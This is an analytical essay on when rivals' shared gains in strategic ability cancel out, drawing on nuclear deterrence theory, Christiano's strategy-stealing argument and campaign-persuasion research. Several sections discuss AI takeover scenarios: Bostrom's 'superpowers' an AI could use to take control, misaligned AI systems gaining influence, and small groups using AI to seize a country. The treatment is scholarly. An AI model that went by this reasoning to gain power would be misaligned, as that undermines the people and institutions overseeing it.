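# Shared gains in strategic ability: when they change outcomes and when they cancel out

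## Relative and absolute strategic ability

Strategic ability is skill at forming plans with many steps, coordinating people or machines to carry them out, and adapting when opponents respond. In war, politics and business, a faction with more of it than its rivals tends to beat them. It is much less clear what happens when every faction gets an equally good strategist at about the same time. The gains may cancel out, because each side plans better but also faces better plans. Or they may make possible an action that was too difficult for anyone before, such as coordinating a very large secret effort or changing many institutions at once. The outcome then depends a good deal on who tries it first and whether anyone can stop it. This question is older than computers, but it has become topical because AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks and rivals can often rent the same system.

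### Height and reach

Two siblings want a jar of biscuits that stands on a high shelf. If one is taller, she has a *relative advantage*, which means being better than one's rivals, and she will probably win a scuffle over the jar. Suppose both then grow ten centimetres in a year. This is a *shared gain*, a rise in ability that all rivals obtain at about the same time, and it doesn't change who will probably win the scuffle. But it does raise their *absolute ability*, which is what someone can do at all, given the difficulty of the task. Last year the shelf was too high for either sibling to reach the jar, and now both can. The height of the shelf sets a *feasibility threshold*, a level of ability below which an attempt almost always fails and above which it often succeeds.

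A parent who notices may move the jar up a shelf. This is an example of *counter-action*, which is anything rivals or opponents do to detect, block or reverse an action. Counter-action can improve along with the action itself. If the parent is slow, the sibling who gets to the jar first has a *first-move advantage*, the extra benefit of acting before a rival who could do the same. The parent also can't recover biscuits that have already been eaten. The political equivalent is *lock-in*, meaning control that later opposition cannot reverse, or can reverse only with very great effort or loss.

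Relative and absolute strategic ability are easy to confuse. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the dangers of AI, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents: AI agents better than the best groups of humans at predicting people, building coalitions and planning over years. One reader objected that people will use AI tools too, so the best human groups will also improve, and AI systems could become arbitrarily powerful without ever surpassing them. The author accepted this in principle but did not put much hope in it, because most of what strengthens human groups would also be available to AI systems. This reply borrows from the strategy-stealing argument, which holds that any strategy open to one group is also open to an equally placed rival. Whoever is right, comparing people with AI systems does not establish what either would be able to do by then.

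### A plan with thirty steps

Thirty guests are preparing a surprise party, and each has to keep the secret. If each guest keeps it with probability 0.90, the chance that all thirty do is 0.90^30, or about 4%. If the guests are more discreet and each keeps it with probability 0.99, the chance is about 74%.

Now add someone who is trying to find out. A plan has *n* steps. The planner carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, and rivals stop each step with probability *q*. A step comes off only if the planner gets it right and the rivals fail to stop it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), so the whole plan succeeds with probability (*p*(1 − *q*))^*n*. For thirty steps this gives:

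| *p* (planner gets a step right) | *q* (rivals stop a step) | Chance per step | Chance of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | about 4% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.990 | about 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.891 | about 3% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 | about 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.941 | about 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.891 | about 3% |

With no opponents, raising the reliability of each step by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, makes a thirty-step plan about seventeen times as likely to succeed. The effect grows with the length of the plan. The same improvement raises the chance of success from 59% to 95% for a five-step plan, and from about three in 100,000 to 37% for a hundred-step plan. Feasibility thresholds therefore matter most for long plans. These thresholds are more gradual than sharp. A thirty-step plan has a 10% chance of success when each step succeeds 93% of the time, an even chance at just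 under 98%, and a 90% chance only at 99.6%.

The lower rows add opponents. If the planner improves and the rivals do not, the plan's chance of success rises from 3% to 55%. If the rivals also go from stopping one step in a hundred to stopping five, the chance is 16%, still about five times the original. If they reach ten in a hundred, the chance is exactly the original 3%, because the planner has cut errors from ten steps in a hundred to one while the rivals have raised interceptions from one to ten, and 0.99 × 0.90 equals 0.90 × 0.99. Further improvement by the planner would hardly help, since even a planner who never made a mistake would fail about 96% of the time against these rivals. A threshold therefore matters only if counter-action improves more slowly than the action.

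The formula is crude, and each of its three main simplifications can change the answer a lot. First, it treats the steps as independent, but real steps often succeed or fail together because the same informer knows about all of them or they rest on the same mistaken assumption. If the steps were perfectly linked, a plan with *p* at 0.90 and *q* at 0.01 would succeed 89% of the time instead of 3%. Second, the formula assumes that one failed step ruins the plan. With *p* at 0.90 and no opponents, a plan that can absorb three failed steps out of thirty succeeds about 65% of the time, against 4% for one that can absorb none. Third, the formula allows no second attempts. One retry at each step, without penalty, would raise *p* from 0.90 to 0.99, the same improvement as between the table's first two rows. In a power struggle, retries usually do carry a penalty, since a failed attempt tends to warn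 the people it was aimed at. Still, building slack into a plan may help as much as executing each step better, and the numbers above are best read as a guide to direction, not as estimates for any real plot.

### Bombs beyond a certain number

Strategists after 1945 had to consider both kinds of improvement at once. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, began with the air war that had just ended. Bombers flew faster and higher than before, which favoured the attacker, but radar and shells that burst near their target favoured the defender, and he judged that these advances roughly offset each other. Bombing was therefore decisive only through its cumulative effect, after long campaigns for control of the air.

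The atomic bomb broke this pattern. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), the collection that includes that chapter, considers a country with 5,000 bombs facing a rival that would lose practically all its industry to 500 hits. Unlike a chain of thirty steps, such a raid consists of thousands of separate attempts, and only a tenth of them have to work, so a defence that stops 90% still loses the cities. The same volume discusses a plan that does resemble a chain. The chemist Harold Urey had reportedly warned that an enemy could check twenty bombs in twenty trunks into the baggage rooms of twenty railway stations. Brodie replied that two or three bombs might get into the country by stealth, but the police would probably find the fourth or fifth, and one discovery would alert the victim to everything. If each trunk has a one in five chance of being found, the chance that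 all twenty stay hidden is about 1%, so this plan falls well short of the threshold, although the raid with the same weapon is well over it.

Once an attacker can destroy the other side's cities, more bombs add little. Brodie and colleagues held that if 2,000 bombs are enough for either party to wreck the other's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000. They did not expect governments to stop once they had enough, because nobody could work out in advance how many that was, contingencies would call for a margin, and having more would always bring some political capital.

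Since interception could not save the cities, the remaining counter-action was retaliation. Brodie thought retaliation did not have to be certain. A good chance of it, or a belief that there was a good chance, would make aggression a bad bargain, and then it would matter relatively little which side had more bombs. By the same reasoning he feared a monopoly, above all a concealed one, because nothing would deter a state that had crossed the threshold alone. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, added that a state deters an attack by being able to strike back after it. Matching the enemy's arsenal does not ensure this, because one obsolete bomb might destroy many jets and missiles where they stand. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz as saying that where both sides can strike back, "force comparisons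 are irrelevant."

Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, his 1988 reply to the scholar John Mueller. He distinguished two senses in which a country can win a war. It can end up better off than it was before the war, or better off than if it had conceded. Britain and France won the Second World War only in the second sense, which was enough to justify fighting. No country would win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. American officials nonetheless kept judging outcomes in relative terms. In a 1972 memorandum, the White House asked for forces that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. Jervis called this thinking "remarkably apolitical" because it ignores whether the side in better shape would regret having fought.

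Mueller himself thought the threshold was lower. He argued that conventional war between modern states was already ruinous, and that people who would not jump from the fiftieth floor would not jump from the fifth either. Jervis answered that conventional war lets at least one side hope for a quick and profitable victory, as Germany had in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967. That answer seems right, though incomplete. It also makes the nuclear case unusual among shared gains. Neither superpower gained an advantage over the other by acquiring the ability to destroy it, but the outcome changed for both, because both would now lose a war that either might once have won.

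Some scholars doubt that numbers really stopped mattering. Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, introduced several scholars' second thoughts on Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. One of them, Nina Tannenwald, pointed out that nuclear states never behaved as if the theory were true, and kept pursuing missile defences and larger or better arsenals. This could mean that governments misunderstood their position, as Jervis believed, or that the position was less secure than he supposed. Another contributor, Charles Glaser, explained why it ought to be secure. A retaliating state needs to hit somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down its enemy's society, and each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. A first strike that destroyed 97% of those warheads would still leave the victim with 300. But Glaser also reported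 research by Brendan Green and Austin Long that American intelligence had put Soviet forces at greater risk than anyone outside government knew, and an argument by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that newer technology makes such forces easier to find. Rich states can pay to keep theirs safe. But if one side gets better at finding the other's weapons and the other side does nothing, comparisons of strength start to matter again.

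The dispute continues in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026), which restates Brodie's position for present American policy. Preble and Ruiz argue that a state needs a force that can survive an attack and answer it, and that weapons beyond that invite countermeasures without adding security. They argue mainly against Matthew Kroenig, whose 2018 book defends the view that strategic superiority matters. Advocates of superiority cite the Cuban missile crisis and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, among others. Preble and Ruiz examine the same crises and find that the leaders involved did not experience superiority as leverage. Both sides rely on a small sample of four crises, each unusual in its own way.

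### Bostrom's two measures and Davis's objection

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that uses both relative and absolute measures. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an AI system might use to take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. These are extreme relative measures, because a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Two rivals therefore cannot both have the same superpower, and a shared gain in strategising, however large, would give nobody the strategising superpower.

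Bostrom's other measure does not involve rivals. A set of capabilities exceeds the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. A "singleton" is an actor with internal coordination and no opponents, and "wise" means patient and alert to risks that could end its existence. The threshold seems to be low, and current human intelligence would be enough, because the definition assumes such favorable conditions. In the terms of the model above, a singleton has a *q* of zero and, because it is patient, can retry as many times as it can survive, so even a clumsy planner eventually completes a long plan. Humanity doesn't meet these conditions, since most of what stops people from doing enormous things together is other people. Knowing that a group has passed an absolute threshold of this kind is therefore little help in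 predicting the outcome of a struggle between factions.

Both measures rest on the assumption that more intelligence brings more power, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over other animals. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) replied that the much larger increase that came before humans did not bring such power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to relate to humans as humans do to mice, Davis wrote, but perhaps it will relate to them as elephants do to mice. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

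The facts both men rely on are what we would expect if a threshold were involved. If better brains raised the reliability of each step in a thirty-step plan from 0.50 to 0.80, the plan would still fail more than 99% of the time. A smaller improvement, from 0.80 to 0.99, would then raise its chance of success to 74%. Nobody has measured anything like this in elephants, so the fit is only suggestive. It also doesn't answer Davis's underlying doubt about whether the next increase in intelligence would improve the steps that hold a plan back. Some steps depend on money, loyal subordinates or the weather.

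Davis also argued that a machine running a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied that Davis was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom had made, and that saving time is the very ability to worry about. Researchers who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, though MIRI conceded that they might still have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator. Davis is right about tasks that don't change while the machine works on them. In a struggle, opponents can act while a slow machine is thinking, so speed can decide whether a plan is complete before they organise. If all factions get the same speed, none of them gains on the others, but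 a court or an electorate that still works at its old pace may be too slow to stop any of them.

### Four questions

Four questions separate gains that cancel out from gains that change what happens.

1. *Was the action infeasible before, or only rare?* If somebody managed it with older means, the threshold was not where it seemed, and the action may have been rare for want of a motive or an opportunity. A rise in ability then makes a familiar thing more common. The stronger claim, that something new has become possible, needs a record of attempts that failed for lack of skill, or a good reason why nobody tried.

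2. *Did all sides really obtain the ability?* Rivals may have access to the same technique and still differ in the money, organisation or time they need to use it. A lead of a few months counts as a monopoly if the action takes a few weeks, and Brodie's worry about a state that holds the bomb alone then applies.

3. *Did counter-action improve equally?* Detecting a plan, blocking it and reversing it afterwards are separate skills, and the same tools may help with one and do nothing for another. The comparison to make is between the planner's fall in errors and the opponents' rise in interceptions, as in the table's last row, where the two match.

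4. *Did the outcome change, and for whom?* Two factions can each gain a new ability and keep exactly the shares of power they had, while people who belong to neither lose a great deal. They can also both end up worse off. The American and Soviet arsenals left neither government able to conquer the other, and put the inhabitants of every large city in both countries within reach of an attack that might be over in a day.

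## The argument that shared ability leaves the balance unchanged

The strategy-stealing argument is the basic case for thinking that only relative advantage matters. If two equally rich factions hire equally good strategists, neither should expect to gain on the other. The argument is named after a proof about board games, which shows what the argument requires but reaches a rather different conclusion from the one people now use it to support.

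### A proof about Hex

Hex is a two-player game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite edges. The players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and the stones never move. The first player to join their two edges with an unbroken chain of stones wins. The proof concerns which player can force a win.

1. A game of Hex always has a winner, because on a full board exactly one player has a complete chain. The game is also finite and hides nothing from either side, so one of the two players must have a strategy that beats every defence.
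2. Suppose that the second player has it.
3. The first player can then put her opening stone anywhere, ignore it, and behave as if she were the second player, using the winning strategy herself. If the strategy ever calls for the cell where the ignored stone lies, she places a stone somewhere else and ignores that one instead.
4. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she wins. But both players cannot win the same game, so the supposition in step 2 was false, and the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

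The argument works even if nobody knows what the strategy is. It requires that the two sides be interchangeable, so that a plan for one is also a plan for the other, and that an extra move be harmless. Chess fails the second condition, since a player sometimes loses only because she has to move. Go, in its usual form, fails the first, since White gets some points for moving second and Black can't collect them by passing.

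Between two perfect players of Hex, then, whoever moves first always wins. Between two beginners, the opening move probably matters little, since their later mistakes will matter more. If both improve to perfection, their gains do not cancel, because the first player's slight advantage becomes a certain win. Experienced players often offset this advantage with a rule that lets the second player swap sides after seeing the opening move. Later writers kept the copying step of the proof but left out the order of turns.

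### Coalitions that copy each other

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor uses copying to show what share of power a large coalition can secure. In her games, all players choose an action simultaneously, then divide a fixed prize. The games are symmetric, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose thirty players form two coalitions, one of ten and one of twenty. The twenty can split into two groups of ten, and each group can choose its actions the same way the rival ten do. By symmetry, all three groups expect the same share, so the larger coalition can expect two thirds of the prize. In general, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation.

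This result holds whatever the actions are. If everyone learns to do something that nobody could do before, the players are in a new game, but the larger coalition keeps its guarantee as long as the new game is symmetric and the prize is fixed. Crossing a feasibility threshold is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

However, the guarantee covers only *expected* shares. Suppose two equal parties each hold half of a country's offices and neither can dislodge the other. Both then learn how to seize every office in one night, and whichever tries first succeeds. If each is equally likely to be first, each still expects half the offices, so the balance between them is unchanged, but the country goes from divided government to one-party rule.

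Minorities get no guarantee. Taylor describes another symmetric game, in which the prize goes to the players who choose the most popular option. A majority that secretly agrees on a random option takes nearly everything, because outsiders can only guess which one it chose. With a thousand options, the outsiders can expect at most a thousandth of the prize between them. Even large coalitions may do worse than their size suggests, as a commenter pointed out: in some games, a coalition of almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half.

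Taylor also acknowledged that the model is far from real contests. A coalition must know something about its rival's strategy before it can copy it, and a real strategy depends on its user's situation. A plan for a faction that holds the capital would be little use to one in the hills. She suggested that players might instead copy a general method for turning their own situation into a plan for gaining resources, but said it was not obvious how to infer a rival's method from its actions.

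### Christiano's 1% and 99%

Most discussions of AI refer to the version in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that AI systems whose goals people do not share control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, people should end up with 99% of the influence over the future. This requires that for any strategy the AI systems could use, an equally large group of people has a similar one that captures about as much "flexible" influence, which they can decide how to use later. Money is the easiest case, because a group can copy an investment plan exactly, and the only difference is who receives the returns.

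Christiano considered the assumption a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true, and a useful starting point for asking what could go wrong. The 23 readers who gave a probability on the post's page that the approximation is good enough were generally more doubtful. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. They chose to take part, so their answers reflect only the opinions of interested readers.

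He worried most that the assumption could fail because people might not manage to build AI systems that pursue human goals. Building a very capable AI system would then be a good plan only for someone who happened to share the system's goals. This problem matters less when all the rivals are human, because it affects every faction that uses the same system. But he listed ten other ways the assumption could fail, and about half of them apply to ordinary political opponents.

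Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, sorted most of the list under three headings. The first is that some goals are easier to pursue than others. A company can tell which of its managers are raising next quarter's sales more quickly than a ministry can tell which of its managers are making the population wiser. Christiano feared that large groups might work much better when they pursue targets with quickly measurable results, which would give those groups an advantage that others couldn't copy. A simple ideology may also make it easier to persuade people or unite a coalition. If two movements become equally skilled at persuasion, the one with the simpler message may gain more members. Christiano was fairly optimistic about coordination, because groups with complicated aims can still pool their influence through votes, trusted intermediaries or even lotteries.

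Finnveden's second point is that real contests are not zero-sum, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Christiano imagined a world in which 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The 1% might threaten to destroy everything unless they get an even split, and the 99% cannot copy this strategy. He had no firm view on how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal. A shared gain could alter the balance here, because a group with 1% of the resources can make the threat only if 1% is enough to do the damage. If better technology or planning gives every group that capacity, the small group may bargain its share up from 1% towards 50% without becoming more skilled than anyone else.

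Finnveden also mentioned groups that want their rivals to have less, and small groups that leave disaster prevention to larger ones but benefit from it just as much. A reckless faction has a similar advantage if it accepts risks that others refuse to take. Christiano thought recklessness was not a big deal, because causing extinction on purpose would be much easier than causing it by accident. He added that this depends on the technology available at the time and that he could easily be wrong.

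Lastly, people want other things besides influence. If a group with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on shaping the future, and everyone else spends only a tenth of theirs, the group might end up with about 10% of the influence. Scruples can have the same effect, because a party that refuses to bribe judges gives up plans that others can use. A majority can answer some of this without copying the minority's strategy. It can tax saving, agree to crush the unscrupulous, or stop a minority from doing something harmful. Christiano thought that in practice a large coalition would rely on these forms of counter-action as well.

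### The chair of the council

Christiano also gave an example of a strategy that only one side can use, even when both sides are equally skilled. In a parliament with obscure rules, a member may be able to make a manoeuvre that favours her own side and that her opponents can't repeat. He didn't specify the rules, but a well-known puzzle about voting shows how this could happen.

Three equal blocs on a council have to choose between a road, a school and a park. The first bloc ranks them road, school, park. The second ranks them school, park, road, and the third ranks them park, road, school. One majority prefers the road to the school, another prefers the school to the park, and another prefers the park to the road, so the result depends on the order of the votes. The chair belongs to the first bloc and wants the road. If members always vote for the option they like better, she can get it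 by holding a vote between the school and the park, which the school wins, and then a vote between the school and the road, which the road wins.

Suppose that every bloc learns to plan ahead. If the chair kept the original order, members would realise that the school would lose to the road in the second round, so the park would win the first-round vote and then beat the road. She therefore puts the road against the park first, and the winner against the school. The third bloc likes the park best, but it can see that the park would then lose to the school, which it likes least. So it votes for the road, which goes on to beat the school. The chair still gets the road, even though all three blocs now plan ahead.

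The chair's advantage comes from her office, and her opponents can match it only by taking that office or changing the rules. Christiano therefore suggested that copying may be possible only between whole groups that can still set up a different parliament, and he was not sure it would work even then.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the discussion under Christiano's post, asked how one side could copy a plan that it can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that the second side doesn't have to copy the plan, only to use whatever procedure the first side used to find it. That is a good answer when both sides use the same AI system, since a side that suspects its opponent has a clever plan can ask the system for one of its own. But this doesn't let the second side discover the first side's plan or stop it in time.

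Dai then questioned whether the two sides would use the same procedure. One AI system might plan directly for a long-term goal, while another serves the more immediate wishes of a person who has not worked out what she wants in the long run. Christiano answered that the second system could gather resources that are useful for many different goals. If its user expected the rival's resources to be more valuable, the system could go after those as well. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is taking the better squares, but you can't do anything about it unless you let a machine that plays purely to win make all your decisions.

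Christiano left the chess example unanswered, and it applies to human factions too. Suppose two parties rent the same system, and one lets it act freely while the other has a committee check every recommendation. Despite equal access, the cautious party may be slower and may reject good moves because nobody on the committee understands them. It can catch up by giving up its checks, but that is a real loss even if the balance of power then stays the same.

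Dai also thought that coordination between rivals might remain hard. Christiano expected groups with different aims to reach efficient bargains eventually, since otherwise there would be changes that everyone preferred, though he acknowledged that bargaining can fail. If Dai is right, two factions that have both become more dangerous may fight a ruinous war that each would have made concessions to avoid.

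### One sentence about equal access

The closest political counterpart to these arguments is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a country. The AI systems it considers surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking, weapons design and similar skills. The main risk it describes is that a few executives or officials will have such systems to themselves. Forethought gives equal access only one sentence, saying that if everybody had these capabilities, a takeover by a small group would still be hard because different actors could keep each other in check. The report then turns immediately to why access might become concentrated. Elsewhere it uses a similar phrase about actors keeping each other in check, but there it means powerful people who have agreed in advance that no small group should seize power.

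As a prediction, the sentence assumes that other actors will notice the attempt, want to stop it, have the means to do so, and act before it is over. Forethought addresses several of these conditions in its recommendations. It wants companies to disclose who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. It would give strategic capabilities to the public where possible, and otherwise to auditors, employees, all political parties and foreign governments. It warns that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people control most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it. It also calls for a broad consensus against seizures of power, which could affect whether others would want to resist.

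Time is harder to provide. Forethought itself observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The rest of the army was presumably more than strong enough to stop them but did not act. Equal access makes a mutual check possible, but its success depends on how quickly people can agree to use it.

### Traps and planning depth

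A different challenge comes from an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts two ways AI systems might improve as a country spends more on them. Improvement could be gradual, so that a small lead in resources brings a small lead in ability, or abrupt, so that a small lead in resources takes one country past an important threshold while its rival is still below it. A country that is behind has much more to fear in the abrupt case, and so more reason to attack early. The paper also describes an intermediate case of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas such as cyber-security.

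Pruet and colleagues use planning as their example of an abrupt gain. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge the consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information. Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until one follows their consequences far enough. Moving supplies to a better-looking route might be one. Once a side can plan beyond the depth of a trap, it can set traps that an opponent without that ability cannot avoid, so they expect a country's options to increase in jumps.

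Take a trap that becomes visible only to someone who looks seven decisions ahead:

| A's horizon | B's horizon | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Neither side sees the trap |
| 9 | 5 | A sets it and B falls in |
| 9 | 9 | Both see it and B makes another move |

A moderate improvement by A changes the result completely between the first and second rows, and the same improvement by B changes it back in the third. The effect is sudden but still relative, and the paper accordingly describes it as a disparity between the two sides' planning. The size of the disparity is a poor guide to the result, though, because the result depends on whether the trap lies between the two horizons. If A looks twenty decisions ahead and B twelve, the gap of eight is larger than the depth of the trap, but B can see the trap too.

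A better planner is more likely to finish a thirty-step plan even if she has no competitors, but a trap works only if an opponent falls into it. A trap can still work when both sides have more foresight, because the opponent may see it and have no better move. Even so, the argument gives no reason to think that if two sides plan equally deeply, either will gain an advantage over the other.

Pruet and colleagues cite *Tree of Thoughts*, which describes a method for getting language models to explore several lines of reasoning, for the planning horizon. They cite an economic model by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, in which people differ in how many steps they reason about one another, for traps that one side cannot avoid. Neither work studies traps in a sequence of moves. Research on game-playing programs comes closer. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*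 (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) compares two ways of searching for a good move. Minimax search works through the possible moves and replies to a certain depth, while UCT samples lines of play and concentrates on those that look promising.

"On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning" reports that shallow traps, which bring a loss within a few moves, are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. Minimax search could find these traps in chess, but UCT, which samples possible lines of play, could not and spent much of its time searching far deeper than necessary. Looking further ahead therefore doesn't protect a player who fails to examine the right moves, and two sides that look equally far ahead may still have different blind spots. Rivals that rent the same AI system would probably share the same blind spots, which ought to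 make them more evenly matched than rivals that build their own. Nobody has measured whether politics and war have as many traps as chess or as few as Go.

### When a shared gain should cancel

For the balance to stay the same, the rivals must be competing for something fixed that neither can destroy or credibly threaten to destroy. They must be in similar positions, so that a useful move for one is also open to the other. Neither can be favoured by an office, location, scruple or easily explained goal. They must get the new ability at about the same time, along with the money, computing power and freedom to use it. If one moves first, the other must have time to respond before the result becomes permanent.

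These conditions preserve the rivals' shares of power, but the result may still change for everyone else. For the outcome to stay the same too, the shared gain must not make the contest more decisive or much more harmful to people outside it. The contest did become more decisive when both parties learned to seize the country in one night. An election between two large, established parties comes closer to meeting these conditions than most struggles for power, because the number of seats is fixed, both sides know the date, and the loser can usually try again.

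## Election campaigns, where gains on both sides largely offset

An election fills a fixed number of offices, so one party can gain a seat only if another loses it. The United States will still have one president and 435 voting members of the House of Representatives even if both parties get better at persuasion. Skill in persuasion is therefore more likely to be mainly a relative advantage in elections than in other settings.

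Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, of whom 5,200 favour the Green candidate and 4,800 the Orange one. Each campaign talks to all the other side's supporters and wins over 2% of them. Green gains 96 votes and loses 104, so its lead slips from 400 to 384. If both campaigns become five times as persuasive, Green gains 480 and loses 520, and still wins by 320. But if only Orange improves, Orange wins by 448. The shared gain shrinks Green's lead a little because the more popular side has more supporters to lose. With a smaller lead, a chance event such as a storm on polling day could be more likely to change the result.

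### What an advertising lead is worth

Campaigns advertise most heavily where the race is close and people were likely to vote anyway, so simply comparing places with many and few ads is misleading. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) avoids this problem by using the borders of television markets. Federal rules tie nearly every American county to one local market, and candidates buy airtime for a whole market at once. Counties along a border contain only about 5% of a market's people, so they have little influence on how much airtime a campaign buys.

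Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets across the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, and used audience data to estimate how many ads people saw. Fayette and Shelby, for example, are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois. Fayette gets its television from St. Louis, whose stations also serve Missouri, where the 2008 presidential race was very close. In the last sixty days of that campaign, stations in Fayette's market broadcast thousands of presidential ads, while those in Shelby's broadcast fewer than twenty.

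The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout. But when the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between their vote shares moved by about half a percentage point in favour of the candidate with more ads.

In 2008, the average adult saw about 45 ads for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculated that the ads affected about 2.2 million voting decisions, many of which offset one another. If Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his margin would have shrunk by a little over half a million votes. He would still have won comfortably, but a shift of that size could decide a close election. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimated that without any advertising, and with everything else unchanged, three states would have gone to the other party in 2000. Even when campaigns are equally skilled, their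 effects don't cancel exactly in every state, because they spend unequal amounts in different places.

Rival campaigns tend to match each other's advertising. Between 2000 and 2018, the two parties had nearly the same number of ad broadcasts on average in races for most offices, although Democrats had a modest lead in presidential races. A lead of 100 broadcasts added only about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in a presidential race, but about 0.35 points in a race for state treasurer, where voters know much less about the candidates.

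Spenkuch and Toniatti thought that ads worked mostly by changing which party's supporters voted. In Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, Spenkuch described the aim as getting supporters "off the couch and to the polls." If ads worked only this way, a presidential candidate's ads should also help the party's candidates for lower offices, but between 2000 and 2018 they did not consistently do so. However ads work, the opponent can respond with the same kind of ad.

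### When there is little to cancel

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, questioned whether campaign contact persuades enough voters for there to be much to offset. They combined 40 earlier field studies with nine of their own, most of them experiments in which a real campaign contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and the highest estimate they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. Earlier contact often changed people's minds for a while, but the effect faded before election day.

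Campaigns had more effect when voters had no party label to go by. In referendums, contact from a campaign moved the vote by about three percentage points.

Kalla and Broockman pointed out that opponents' replies can't explain the near-zero result, because an opponent would have to know which voters the campaign had contacted and reply only to them. They concluded that campaign contact has no average effect to cancel. But they also argued that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have heard the arguments from both sides and mostly follow their party. One more leaflet may do nothing in a race where both sides are already campaigning, though their result doesn't show what would happen if one side stayed silent for the whole campaign. Their evidence on television was also weak, because the margins of error in the two late-campaign experiments, nearly two points and over three, were too wide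 to rule out the half-point effect that Spenkuch and Toniatti found.

### Better targeting, first on one side and then the other

Data-driven targeting means using records and surveys to predict which voters a message might influence. The Republicans had an early lead in 2004, when George W. Bush's campaign combined voter files with consumer data. The Democrats built their own databases over the next few years, and by 2012 most observers thought Obama's campaign was ahead. After losing that election, the Republicans invested heavily in data and testing. Neither party kept a clear lead for more than an election or two, although catching up took several years and a lot of money.

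The lead may not have been worth much while it lasted. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite an internal estimate that better targeting made the Obama campaign's television advertising about 14% more efficient in 2012 than in 2008. The average adult saw 45 ads for Obama in 2008, so a gain of that size would be like showing each adult six more. At their estimated rate, that would add about a seventh of a percentage point to his margin. Targeting had larger effects on doorstep campaigning and online outreach, so the television gain is only part of its value.

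Working America, the canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, achieved a more impressive result. It ran trials early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman reported that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. A rival could copy the method, but would need enough money and staff to run large experiments before the main campaigning began. The method also failed to find persuadable groups in some elections.

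### AI systems against champion debaters

Language models can now hold the conversation themselves. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment, published by Kobi Hackenburg and others in 2025, that involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiment found that extra training and good instructions increased a model's persuasiveness more than making it larger did. This makes it easier for rivals to catch up, because writing better instructions costs much less than building a bigger model.

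*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of AI with skilled humans. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

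| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
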